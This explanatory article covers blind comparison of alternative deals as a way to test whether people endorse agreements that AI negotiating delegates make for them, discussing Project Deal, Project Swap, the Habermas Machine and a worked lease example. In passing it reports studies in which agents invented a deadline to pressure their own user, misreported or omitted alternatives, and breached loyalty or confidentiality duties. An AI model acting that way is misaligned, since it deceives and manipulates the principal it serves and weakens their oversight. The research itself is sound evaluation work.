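# Blind comparison of alternative deals as a test of whether a principal endorses an AI delegate's deal

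## What a blind comparison of deals is

A blind comparison of deals tests whether a person endorses an agreement that an AI agent made for them. An evaluator shows the person that agreement alongside others the agent might have reached, without revealing which one the agent made, and asks the person to rank them. If people consistently rank the agent's deal at or near the top, this is some evidence that the agent bargained for what they wanted.

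AI agents have begun to negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and second-hand sales for individuals, and researchers evaluate them in several ways. One is to define the user's goals in advance and score the agent against them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI agents bargaining over supply contracts, fixes each firm's payoffs and compares the agents' play with a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, the pattern of offers and acceptances that game theory predicts for rational bargainers who revise their beliefs as offers come in. That works well for a firm whose aim is profit, but someone looking for a flat or a job has no payoff table to provide. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) warns against relying on results alone, because it found that AI agents whose overall results resembled those of human traders traded quite differently. It recommends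 also checking whether the agent's strategy fits the user's intent, tolerance for risk and sense of what is normal. Blind comparison addresses the same concern through the user's own judgement of the finished deal.

### Who is involved, and what endorsement means

The vocabulary comes from the law of agency, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. The principal is the person on whose behalf a deal is negotiated. The counterparty is the other side, either a person or that person's own agent. The delegate is the AI agent that negotiates and closes the deal for the principal. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave people three kinds of AI help in a bargaining game: an Advisor that recommended a move which the player could change, a Coach that commented on a move the player had drafted, and a Delegate that made the move itself. Players could read the Delegate's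 reasons but could not veto or alter what it did. Because a delegate closes the deal itself, the principal may not look at the deal properly until afterwards, whereas someone who edits every offer knows it well by the time it closes.

A deal is the full set of terms that bind both sides, so a lease with a dog clause and the same lease without one are two different deals. The no-deal option is what the principal has if nobody signs, such as the old flat, the unsold bicycle or another month of looking. Surplus is how much better a deal is for one side than no deal, measured in money.

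Endorsement is the principal's considered acceptance of a deal as one made in their interest. It requires more than permission. A principal may tell a delegate to accept anything above $400, get $401, and feel on reflection that the delegate hardly tried. Endorsement also differs from good conduct by the delegate. *Faithful Delegates* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 AI models against duties that agency law imposes on human agents, including loyalty, staying within one's authority and keeping the principal's secrets. The models breached at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached. Some of those breaches would not show in the terms, such as mentioning a medical detail to a landlord who didn't act on it, and a principal could sincerely endorse the resulting deal.

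### The four parts of the design

In a blind comparison, the principal judges a set of deals without knowing the source of each one and without the delegate's own account. Removing any of these conditions makes it a different test.

The principal sees the delegate's deal beside at least one alternative deal, which the delegate did not conclude. The evaluator can construct the alternatives or get them from a re-run, which repeats the negotiation from the same starting point with the same or another delegate. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which came close to the full design, agents traded goods for employees in four parallel runs of one market, and the employees ranked the resulting bundles before they learned which run was real.

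The source of each deal stays hidden until the reveal, when the principal learns which one was the delegate's. Otherwise, a principal who distrusts AI can mark a good deal down because the delegate made it, and an enthusiast can mark a bad one up. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 243 players each played three games and then said which kind of help they would choose next time: 44% wanted the Advisor, 19% the Delegate, and 21% none, some of them because they did not trust AI. Yet only groups with access to the Delegate seemed to gain more from trade than groups without AI, though the gain did not remain significant after the researchers corrected for testing several conditions.

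The principal ranks the deals before seeing the delegate's own account of its deal and why it is good. Delegates sometimes do more than describe the terms. In one exchange in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent invented a two-minute time limit to pressure its own user into accepting.

Finally, the judge is the principal, not an expert, a second AI model or a formula. Liu's benchmark uses a formula as its principal, a short program that approves any offer at or above its current limit. This lets a researcher detect a delegate that oversteps its authority, but the program gives the same approval to an offer exactly at the limit and to one far above it. A blind comparison needs a judge who can tell which of two acceptable deals is better.

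"Blind" is also used in double-blind bidding, a way of settling disputes in which the two sides hide their offers from each other. Each party enters a confidential figure into a settlement service. For example, an injured driver might ask for $9,000 and an insurer offer $8,600. If they have agreed beforehand to settle when their figures are within 10% of each other, the software declares a settlement, typically at the midpoint of $8,800. If the figures are too far apart, neither party learns the other's. A blind comparison of deals takes place after the bargaining is over, and the counterparty need not take part in the judging. The principal reads every term of every deal but is not told which one the delegate made.

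### Why "are you satisfied?" is weak evidence

Showing the principal the deal and asking whether they are satisfied would take much less work than a blind comparison, but they would be judging the deal without knowing what else the counterparty would have signed. The last thing they heard about it would also probably be the delegate's praise.

A delegate can lose much of a deal's value without the principal noticing, as Liu showed with a simple rule-based negotiator. On a scale where 0 is an agreement exactly at the principal's limit and 1 is the best a faithful delegate could get, the negotiator averaged 0.70. Liu then added one sentence to its messages that told the counterparty the limit, and changed nothing else. Every agreement now landed exactly on the limit, scoring 0.00, though the principal had said they would accept those terms. The typical loss would be smaller outside the benchmark,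 because Liu scripted the counterparty to fully exploit a disclosed limit, which current AI counterparties often fail to do. A principal who saw only the final figure would still be unable to detect the loss.

Research on human negotiators suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to how good a deal is, even for people who did the bargaining themselves. In *What makes negotiators happy*, Novemsky and Schweitzer (2004) had business students haggle in pairs over a used truck and then say how satisfied they were. Agreed prices ranged from $3,600 to $5,800, but price explained less than 1% of the variation in buyers' satisfaction and about 6% of the variation in sellers'. The students weren't told how others had done, yet their guesses at how they compared with others in the same role explained far more of the variation, about 23% for buyers and 17% for sellers.

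Satisfaction did change when the experimenters supplied a comparison. In another study by Novemsky and Schweitzer, people at a railway station read about buying an old coin for $80 when they would have paid up to $110, and rated their satisfaction on a nine-point scale. The average was 5.68 among readers given no further information, 7.31 among those told that a friend had paid $100 for a similar coin, and 4.41 among those told that the friend had paid $60. The coin, the price and the $30 surplus were the same throughout. Learning the seller's lowest price reduced satisfaction whether that price was far below $80 or close to it. The average was 3.10 when the seller would have taken anything over $30 and 4.73 when the seller's minimum was $70, though the second drop was only marginally significant. Novemsky and Schweitzer's explanation, which a follow-up study supported, is that any mention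 of the seller's minimum makes buyers think of how much less they could have paid.

The course of the negotiation can also affect satisfaction. Galinsky, Seiden, Kim and Medvec published the best-known experiments on this in 2002. In one of them, as Kray and Gelfand (2009) describe it in *Relief versus Regret*, people imagined buying an Oriental rug from a shop owner who either accepted their offer at once or settled after a series of offers and counteroffers. The final price was the same, but buyers whose offer was accepted at once were significantly less satisfied, because they were more inclined to think that they could have done better. Novemsky and Schweitzer, summarising the same experiments, report that negotiators were less satisfied after an immediate acceptance even when they had earned more surplus than those who had to haggle. In *First offers in negotiations*, a review of this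 research, Oesch and Galinsky explain that a negotiator whose first offer is accepted has made no concessions, which is good for the outcome, but is left wondering whether a bolder offer would have been accepted too.

Not everyone reacts with regret. Kray and Gelfand changed the scenario to a job offer that ended at a salary of $50,000 whether the employer said yes immediately or after haggling, and asked 34 students how relieved they felt. Women reported more relief when the employer said yes immediately (5.33 on a seven-point scale, against 4.00 after haggling). Men reported more relief after haggling, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample is tiny and relief is not satisfaction, but the result is a reason to doubt that an evaluator could subtract a standard correction from everyone's ratings.

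A negotiator's satisfaction with a deal also depends on what they compare it to. Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler (2002), in *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations*, found that negotiators who focused on the price they hoped for got better deals than those who focused on the worst price they would accept, but were less satisfied. Reminding them of that worst acceptable price after the negotiation made them more satisfied.

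None of these participants had delegated anything, so applying the results to AI delegates is an inference, though a small one. A delegate's report usually covers the same things that affected satisfaction in the experiments. The delegate may say that the landlord conceded only after six rounds, that other tenants in the building pay more, or that the rent is well below the principal's maximum. All of this could be true, and it would make the principal feel better about the deal without changing its terms. The principal might then rate a delegate that bargained hard but wrote a dry report lower than one that conceded early but wrote an engaging report.

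The coin study also raises a problem for the blind design, which supplies comparisons too. An evaluator can make the delegate's deal look good by comparing it with poor ones, or bad by adding a deal the counterparty would never have signed. Blinding keeps salesmanship from influencing the judgement, but the judgement still depends on which deals are in the set.

### An example: one lease, four versions

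Suppose a tenant has found a flat and asks an AI delegate to negotiate the monthly rent, the length of the lease and whether the tenant may keep a dog. The delegate and the landlord agree on deal A. To find out whether the tenant endorses it, an evaluator puts three alternative deals beside it.

| Deal | Monthly rent | Length | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the delegate's) | $1,950 | 12 months | allowed |
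| B | $1,880 | 12 months | not allowed |
| C | $2,020 | 6 months | allowed |
| D | $1,920 | 12 months | allowed |

The tenant sees the four leases without the note in the first row. If shown only A, the tenant can say little more than whether $1,950 is bearable. With all four, the tenant has to decide how much the dog and a shorter commitment are worth in rent, and may notice that D is the same as A but $30 a month cheaper, or $360 over the year.

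Before the tenant sees anything, and again once the answers are in, the evaluator has a series of choices to make, roughly in this order:

1. Where B, C and D come from. The evaluator can re-run the negotiation or write the leases by hand, and either way needs some ground for believing that the landlord would have signed them. If the landlord would have refused D, a tenant's preference for it is no mark against the delegate.
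2. Which deals to show, how many, and whether signing nothing and looking elsewhere should be among them. With this goes the question to put to the tenant: a full ranking, a single favourite, or a yes or no to each lease.
3. How to hide A. A lease in the delegate's own phrasing, or always at the top of the page, gives itself away. The evaluator also has to make sure that the tenant has not already read the delegate's report.
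4. When to ask. The tenant could rank the leases before the delegate signs, on the day after, or some months into living there with the dog, and the evaluator must decide when the reveal comes.
5. How to count the answers. One tenant's ranking of four leases is thin evidence. Over many tenants or many negotiations the evaluator can work out a win rate, the share of comparisons in which principals prefer the delegate's deal, and must then decide what rate would count as good.
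6. What to conclude about the delegate. If tenants keep choosing D, the delegate may have misread what they wanted, or understood it perfectly well and stopped bargaining $30 too soon.

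## Experiments that came closest to the design

Project Deal is the closest experiment so far to a blind comparison of deals made by AI delegates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran it for one week in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Project Swap, its sequel from September 2026, recorded people's preferences separately from any deal. The Habermas Machine, a 2024 experiment on group discussion, had no delegates or deals, but its participants judged an AI's work alongside a human's.

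### Project Deal: one office, four markets

Anthropic recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and set up a market for things they wanted to get rid of. Each participant had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adding what they had earned from sales and subtracting what they had spent. Anthropic promised participants that they would actually exchange the goods their agents agreed to trade.

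Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads first. After that the participants had no say, and the agents never asked them to approve anything. The market ran on Anthropic's Slack, where a program called on agents at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Anthropic added that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

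The market ran four times in parallel, with the same people and the same instructions.

| Run | Models | Visible on Slack | Goods really exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opus 4.5 for everyone | yes | yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | yes | no |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | no | no |
| D | Opus 4.5 for everyone | no | no |

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's frontier model at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest. In runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting either, so some people had the stronger model in one run and the weaker in the other. Participants did not know that the models varied or which run was real.

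After the trading ended, Anthropic showed each participant what their agent had bought and sold in all four runs and asked them to rank the four bundles from best to worst. Participants also rated how fair each deal was and how satisfied they were with individual deals and with the bundles. Anthropic revealed only afterwards that run A was the real one, and people then met to swap their things. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and reached the ranking questions, and 52 finished it.

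In run A the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items. The deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, but price mattered little in some of them. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, whose principal had let it buy itself a present for under $5, chose 19 ping-pong balls. Two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, free of charge. An analyst looking only at prices would see nothing odd about the snowboard purchase, but the principal would notice at once that he already had the same one.

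### Better prices, similar opinions

Each person's goods and instructions stayed the same in every run, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results across runs. The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the two models did equally well. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

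| Measure | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price of an item the agent sold | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of an item the agent bought | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.63 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.217 points higher | 0.378 |
| Which bundle people ranked higher | Opus for 17 people, Haiku for 11 | 0.345 |

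The two price estimates come from all 782 sales in the four runs. Anthropic compared the same item's prices in different sales and separated the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's. In a simpler comparison of the 44 items that sold in both runs B and C, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average. That figure is higher partly because it doesn't account for the buyer's model. The median price was $12, so a difference of $2.68 is more than a fifth of a typical price.

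Some of the individual gaps were much wider. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus, which asked for $60 and attracted several bidders. It sold for $35 through Haiku, which asked for $40 and let the buyer talk it down. Anthropic cautions that the agents determined which deals took place. If Opus was also better at finding good opportunities, the regression may overstate how much the choice of model changed prices.

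Participants' opinions differed much less between the two models. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, and 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher. If the model made no difference to anyone, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a third of the time. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but chance could easily produce that difference too.

Average fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair. These averages are hard to interpret because someone who thought that one deal had cheated them and another had cheated a colleague could also average 4. A deal can also be fair without being one the principal wanted, as the second snowboard shows.

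Anthropic concluded that users of the weaker model were worse off and did not seem to notice, but added that it had not designed the experiment to explore why. The Decoder's news report on the experiment, *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, said that people with weaker agents "had no idea they were losing out". The survey does not support a claim that strong. More people preferred their Opus bundle than their Haiku bundle, and the satisfaction ratings leaned the same way, but 28 pairs are too few to tell a modest preference from none.

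It is also unclear whether a lower price was always a loss. One participant told Claude in the interview that, because he would be trading with colleagues, it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". If his agent sold something to a workmate for a few dollars less, he might sincerely have ranked that bundle first. By contrast, another participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". A principal may not notice a price gap, or may notice it and accept it willingly.

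Instructions to bargain aggressively made little difference to the agents' results. Items from sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay significantly less. Claude could follow instructions about manner, though. One participant asked for the voice of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent haggled in character throughout.

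If a friendly agent and a pushy one reach similar terms, a principal who ranks the deals by their terms alone can't tell which agent acted as instructed. The participant who wanted to be thought nice cared about how his agent treated people, and he could learn almost nothing about that from a list of items and prices.

### How far Project Deal was a blind comparison

Project Deal got several parts of the design right. The principals judged the results themselves, seeing all four at once and ranking them before the reveal. The alternatives were deals that agents had actually made for those same people, unlike alternatives an evaluator writes by hand. It still fell short of testing whether people endorsed their delegate's deal.

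The tenant's set of leases could include some that the delegate had no part in, but in Project Deal, delegates working from the same interview produced all four bundles. Ranking them could show that one delegate did better than another, or that one run was luckier, but not that all four had made the same mistake. If the interview didn't mention that a participant already owned a snowboard, all four delegates were free to buy one, and the best bundle might still contain a useless purchase. The ranking did not include the option of making no trades or a bundle that a person had negotiated.

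Anthropic also used the rankings mainly to compare models. How often people ranked their run A bundle first would be more useful for judging endorsement, because that was the bundle they actually took home. With four bundles, chance alone would put it first a quarter of the time.

#### People ranked bundles

Each deal has a buyer and a seller, so the 186 deals in run A come to about 5.4 per participant. A participant who ranked run C above run A was comparing one set of five or six purchases and sales with another. The ranking does not show which deals decided it, such as a better price for the bicycle or a book that appeared in only one run. Having Opus as an agent meant about two more deals, a large change to a set of that size, and participants may have disagreed about whether it was an improvement. It probably was for someone clearing out a cupboard, but someone whose agent bought two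 more things they only vaguely wanted might have thought otherwise.

There is still a good reason to rank bundles. Each agent had a limited budget, so money it spent on a bicycle was no longer available for anything else, and a purchase that looks poor on its own may have made sense beside the others. This problem doesn't arise with a single lease, which is the whole deal. For a delegate that shops all week, an evaluator probably needs both a ranking of the bundles and a judgement of the deals inside them. Anthropic did ask about individual deals, but it asked for ratings, which have some of the same weaknesses as any question about satisfaction.

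#### Two runs were visible in advance

Participants could follow runs A and B on Slack while the agents were trading, but for C and D they later saw only a list of results. Someone who had watched their agent negotiate for a bicycle might feel attached to the bundle that contained it. Participants might also have guessed, correctly, that the real market was one of the two they could follow.

This problem affects the comparison of the two models. The 28 people who had both models had one in run B, which was visible, and the other in run C, which was not. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, about half of these people should have had Opus in the visible run, so any effect of visibility should roughly cancel out. But with only 28 people, the split could easily be off by a few, and even a perfect balance leaves extra noise in the rankings.

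Runs A and D could be used to measure that noise. Everyone had Opus in both, so they differed only in visibility and luck. If participants had strong preferences between A and D, that would show that two bundles can seem very different to a principal even when the same model produced both from the same instructions. A preference between Opus and Haiku would have to be stronger than those preferences to be distinguished from noise.

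#### The other side changed too

An evaluator who re-runs one negotiation can keep the counterparty the same and change only the delegate. This is impossible in a market, because everyone is someone else's counterparty. In runs B and C, Anthropic randomly assigned models to all 69 agents, so a participant whose own agent changed from Opus to Haiku also faced a different mix of opponents. Their Haiku bundle might have been worse because Haiku bargained badly, or because a colleague selling to them now had a better agent. The order of turns was also random, and an item could go to someone else before their agent had made an offer.

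Averages can correct for some of this, as Anthropic's price estimates do by separating the effect of the buyer's model from that of the seller's, but a single person's ranking cannot. When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. A seller who preferred the run with the higher price might have been responding to the weakness of the buyer's agent. The same deal would not have been available if every buyer had used Opus.

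#### The ranking changed nothing

Participants received the bundle from run A, the real run, however they ranked the four bundles. They did not know which bundle was theirs, so they had some reason to take all four seriously. But because their rankings had no effect on what they received, they had less reason to check whether they would truly prefer $65 to a bicycle.

An evaluator could raise the stakes by letting the ranking decide which deal goes ahead. This is fairly simple with one tenant and one landlord, provided that the landlord agrees to honour any of the leases. It is harder in a market. If one participant chose the bundle from run B, in which she sold her bicycle to a colleague, the colleague would also have to accept run B, and so would everyone he had traded with in that run. The practical solution would be to have participants vote on the whole market, but then each person's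 ranking would have only a small effect on what they got.

Most volunteers in Project Deal said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Those answers may be more favorable than a random sample of tenants or job applicants would give, because the participants, whom Anthropic describes as self-selected, were employees judging their own company's product. The low prices probably made the answers more favorable too. People can easily accept losing a few dollars on a plush toy, but Project Deal cannot show whether they would accept a bad lease as easily.

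### Project Swap: people ranked the goods

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book they were willing to give away. Each told Claude what they liked to read in a chat of about five minutes, then sent an agent onto an open trading floor to pitch, haggle and swap with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to get a book they would enjoy.

Anthropic also asked participants to rank ten books according to their interests, and compared each ranking with the agent's ranking of the same books. Agents ordered 61% of the 45 possible pairs the same way as their participants, which Anthropic calls surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

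An agent that ordered the books at random would agree with its principal on 50% of pairs, so 61% is not far above chance. Statisticians often rescale such figures so that 0 is a random order and 1 is perfect agreement. If no books are tied, the rescaled figure is twice the share of matching pairs minus one, which here is 2 × 0.61 − 1 = 0.22. If someone offered the agent a swap between two of the ten books, picked at random, it would choose the one its principal liked less about two times in five. Confusing a person's fifth choice with their sixth does them very little harm, but it lowers the 61% as much as confusing their first choice with their last.

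Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. In Project Deal, by contrast, a participant might have disliked a bundle because their agent misunderstood them or because it bargained badly, and the ranking of bundles would look the same in either case. A separate ranking of the goods lets the evaluator check the agent's understanding before any bargaining is involved.

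Once a person has ranked the books, an evaluator can also score any number of re-runs without asking the person anything more. Anthropic repeated every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and nobody could be expected to rank dozens of bundles. In these re-runs, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did, as in Project Deal.

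With this shortcut, the person no longer judges the deal itself. Participants ranked books, and a rule turned their rankings into a score. That may be good enough for swapping books, because the book someone takes home is nearly the whole deal. It would work badly for the lease. A tenant might be able to rank a low rent, a short lease and permission to keep a dog in order of importance, but not know how much extra rent the dog is worth until they see two complete leases side by side. People may also value what they receive differently from how they imagined they would, so they might end up preferring a novel they ranked eighth to one they ranked higher.

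Combining the two experiments would give a stronger test than either alone. Participants could rank the goods, their agents could trade, and the participants could then rank several complete deals without knowing which one the agents had made. If an agent knew a participant's tastes and the participant still ranked its deal last, the fault might lie in the bargaining or in something about the deal that the ranking of goods had missed.

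### The Habermas Machine: an AI's work beside a human's

In both Anthropic experiments, Claude agents produced all the results. An older experiment from another field included a human alternative. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) and called their system the Habermas Machine.

In a study by Tessler and colleagues, members of small groups each wrote down their opinion on a social or political question. One language model drafted statements meant to express what the group had in common, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Human mediators also wrote statements so that participants could compare the two. Over several experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants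 chose the system's statements over the human mediators' about 56% of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased.

Of the 28 people, 17 (61%) preferred their Opus bundle, a larger share than the Habermas Machine's 56%. The Habermas Machine's advantage is more convincing because it rests on far more judgements.

This experiment is useful for testing a delegate because it included a human mediator. People who prefer one AI's deal to another's may still think both are worse than what a competent friend would have got them. An evaluator could ask a human negotiator to bargain for the same principal with the same counterparty and add that deal to the comparison. This would require a second negotiation, but the evaluator would learn whether the principal was better off for having delegated to an AI.

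The mediation experiment is only partly comparable to a test of deals. A mediator serves the whole group, whereas a delegate serves one side against another. A group statement also doesn't need anyone to sign it, so the experiment didn't have to show that its alternatives were available, which is the hardest part of producing alternative deals.

The machine also had an advantage because it chose its statements by predicting how people would rank them, and the test then used people's rankings. That is reasonable for a mediator whose job is to find words that a group will accept. But a delegate trained the same way could learn to produce deals that look attractive in a list, with a low monthly rent at the top and an expensive exit clause further down.

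In both kinds of experiment, readers may be able to tell which statements the machine wrote, even with the author's name removed. If they can, a preference for its statements can't be taken as a judgement of their content. A language model usually writes longer, smoother and more evenly balanced sentences than a person in a hurry. Readers might choose the machine's statement because they like that style, or reject it because they recognise it as AI writing. Deals give fewer such clues than opinions do, since a rent of $1,950 looks the same whoever negotiated it.

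## Producing alternative deals the other side would have accepted

An alternative deal is a fair comparison only if the counterparty would have signed it. Almost any tenant would rather pay $1,500 for the flat than the $1,950 the delegate agreed to, so ranking the cheaper lease first doesn't show whether the tenant endorses the delegate's deal. Evaluators can get alternatives from several sources, which differ mainly in how strong the evidence is that the counterparty would have agreed.

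### What the landlord would sign

Suppose the tenant would pay up to $2,000 a month for a 12-month lease without a dog, $150 more if the dog can stay, and $60 more for a 6-month term. The landlord needs at least $1,850 for that lease, plus $50 for the dog and $80 for the shorter term. Deal A is a 12-month lease that allows the dog, so the tenant's maximum is $2,150 and the landlord's minimum is $1,900. At a rent of $1,950, the tenant has a surplus of $200 a month and the landlord has $50.

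The table does the same sum for the other leases and adds a new one, E, with the dog at $1,850.

| Deal | Rent | Tenant's maximum | Landlord's minimum | Tenant's surplus | Landlord's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 months, dog | $1,950 | $2,150 | $1,900 | $200 | $50 |
| B: 12 months, no dog | $1,880 | $2,000 | $1,850 | $120 | $30 |
| C: 6 months, dog | $2,020 | $2,210 | $1,980 | $190 | $40 |
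| D: 12 months, dog | $1,920 | $2,150 | $1,900 | $230 | $20 |
| E: 12 months, dog | $1,850 | $2,150 | $1,900 | $300 | −$50 |

A deal is feasible if neither side would do better by walking away. The landlord would refuse E, because it leaves him $50 a month worse off than not letting to this tenant. The other four are feasible. (All the figures are monthly, which ignores the fact that C lasts half as long.)

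The most the tenant can gain from any combination of terms is the tenant's maximum minus the landlord's minimum. That is $250 for 12 months with the dog, $230 for 6 months with the dog, $150 for 12 months without it and $130 for 6 months without it. The tenant's best feasible lease is therefore 12 months with the dog at $1,900. The delegate's deal gives the tenant $200 of that $250 surplus, or 80%, and D gives 92%. An evaluator who wrongly thought E was feasible would use $300 as the best possible surplus and calculate the delegate's share as only 67%.

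The surplus scale in Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, works the same way. Its formula is (v − r)/(v* − r), where v is the value of the agreement, r is the principal's limit and v* is the highest value a faithful delegate could get.

A feasible deal may still be very hard to get. The delegate doesn't know that the landlord's minimum is $1,900, and may lose the flat by insisting on that rent. One of Liu's simple test agents never conceded anything, and the counterparty walked away in 97% of scenarios. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* used a chip-trading game and calculated the largest total gain that a group could reach if everyone's private valuations were known. No type of player, human or artificial, averaged more than 80% of it. That percentage measures the whole group's gain, so it isn't comparable with the tenant's 80%. A and D both score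 100% on the group measure, because both create the full $250 and differ only in how they split it.

The evaluator seldom knows the landlord's minimum either, and a small error in estimating it can change the verdict. If the landlord needed $1,930 for a lease with the dog, D would not be feasible, the tenant's best possible surplus would be $220, and the delegate would have captured 91% of it.

### Offers the counterparty made and the delegate declined

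An offer from the landlord is the best evidence of what he would accept. If he offered $1,880 without the dog and the delegate turned him down, then B was available at that moment, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate whether he would have accepted it. Collecting such offers takes almost no work if the delegate's messages are on file.

The evaluator should take the alternative deals from the negotiation messages, not from the delegate's report. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* found that agents gave their simulated users information that contradicted the negotiation so far, or left out an important alternative, in about 13% of negotiations on average, ranging from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The report may therefore omit the declined offer that the principal would most like to have heard about.

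Declined offers can also make the delegate look better than it is. Offers tend to improve as bargaining goes on, so if the landlord moved from $2,050 to $2,000 to $1,950 with all other terms the same, the two earlier offers are worse versions of A. Every tenant would prefer A, so the delegate's wins in these comparisons would be uninformative. A declined offer is most useful when it differs from the final deal in terms other than price, as B does.

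A refusal is weaker evidence of what the other side would accept than an offer is, because people bluff. In one tactic in Liu's benchmark, another person's agent announces a final offer and then improves it after two firm rejections. An evaluator who leaves out D because the landlord once called $1,950 his final offer might be excluding a lease the landlord would have signed.

The messages also contain only the offers that the delegate's questions drew out. If the delegate never mentioned a 6-month term, the landlord probably never priced one. A delegate can draw out more by offering several complete packages at once, which negotiation teachers call MESO (multiple equivalent simultaneous offers). The *post settlement settlement* page from Harvard's Program on Negotiation recommends this for counterparts who are reluctant to negotiate, because it lets a negotiator propose several deals without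 showing a preference for any of them. If a landlord replies that he could accept either the second or the third package, the evaluator can use whichever one doesn't become the deal as an alternative.

### Trading one term against another

An evaluator can also change one term of the signed deal at a time and adjust the rent to offset the change. The landlord signed A, which gave him a surplus of $50, so he has little reason to refuse another lease worth just as much to him.

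| Terms | Rent that gives the landlord $50 | Tenant's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, dog (A) | $1,950 | $200 |
| 12 months, no dog | $1,900 | $100 |
| 6 months, dog | $2,030 | $180 |
| 6 months, no dog | $1,980 | $80 |

A tenant with the preferences described above would rank A first among these four. If the real tenant chose the 6-month lease, the delegate probably misjudged how much the tenant valued being able to leave. These leases are good for checking whether the delegate chose the right terms, but not whether it bargained hard enough, because the landlord does equally well under all of them. To test that, the evaluator needs a lease like D, which has the same terms as A but a lower rent.

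The rent adjustments have to be based on the landlord's costs. Removing the dog saves him $50 a month, so he would take only $50 off the rent for a tenant who gives it up. An evaluator who knows the principal well but hardly knows the counterparty could easily take off $150 instead, because that is what the dog is worth to the tenant. That would produce a lease at $1,800 without the dog, which is $50 below the landlord's minimum.

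To estimate the landlord's costs, the evaluator could look at what other landlords charge for pets, or ask this one, though he may exaggerate if he thinks his answer could reopen the rent. If the lease has many terms to vary, the evaluator can produce dozens of versions that differ by a few dollars, and a tenant's ranking of those would be close to random.

### Improvements found after signing

Howard Raiffa, a Harvard professor of managerial economics, suggested a way for the parties to produce better alternatives themselves. He named the idea in *Post-settlement settlements* (1985). Weiss explains in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* that after reaching an agreement but before carrying it out, the parties ask each other whether they can improve it.

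If the tenant and landlord had signed B, without the dog, they could add the dog and raise the rent by $80, to $1,960. The tenant's surplus would go from $120 to $190 and the landlord's from $30 to $60. Starting from C, they could extend the lease to 12 months and cut the rent by $70, which would turn it into A and make each of them $10 better off. A already creates the full $250, so neither side can gain unless the other loses, and economists call such a deal efficient.

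If both sides accept an improvement, that is excellent evidence that it was feasible, because the landlord agreed to it while free to keep the lease he had. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the delegate did well. A 12-month lease with the dog at $2,150 also can't be improved for both sides, yet the tenant gains nothing from it.

Researchers tried this on a large scale with Inspire, a web-based negotiation system. Users played either a maker of bicycle parts or a bicycle manufacturer, and negotiated the price, delivery time, payment time and returns policy, with 180 possible deals. The system asked each user beforehand how much they valued the different terms. If a pair reached an inefficient agreement, it showed them up to five efficient ones and invited them to keep negotiating. By their own stated preferences, neither could end up worse off than under the agreement they already had.

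Most people who had the chance to improve their deal declined. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (Cray and Kersten, 1999) reports that 318 of the 528 users who reached an agreement had one that could be improved. Only 66 of the 318 (21%) tried to improve it, and 39% of those 66 still did not choose an efficient deal, so only about 40 people, or one in eight of those who had the chance, chose an efficient deal. *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation* (Kersten and Mallory, 1998) reports a similar earlier count, with 18% wishing to continue.

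It is unclear why some users declined. They generally trusted the scoring, with 65% calling it very or extremely useful, compared with 60% of those who continued. How friendly they had found the other side made no difference either. Those who continued had sent more offers, which Cray and Kersten suggest could mean either that they had gained momentum or that they had struggled to reach an agreement and weren't satisfied with it. The companies were also invented, so users who stopped early lost only points.

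Kersten and Mallory argue that refusing an improvement can be reasonable. A negotiator who wants to be compassionate may not mention this when a computer asks her to rate prices and delivery dates, because compassion becomes relevant only when she is dealing with a particular person. A deal with a lower score might then suit her better. Others may distrust a solution that a computer suggests, or just want to be finished. Kersten and Mallory also warn that if researchers can explain any choice by adding an unstated concern afterwards, they can describe every agreement as efficient.

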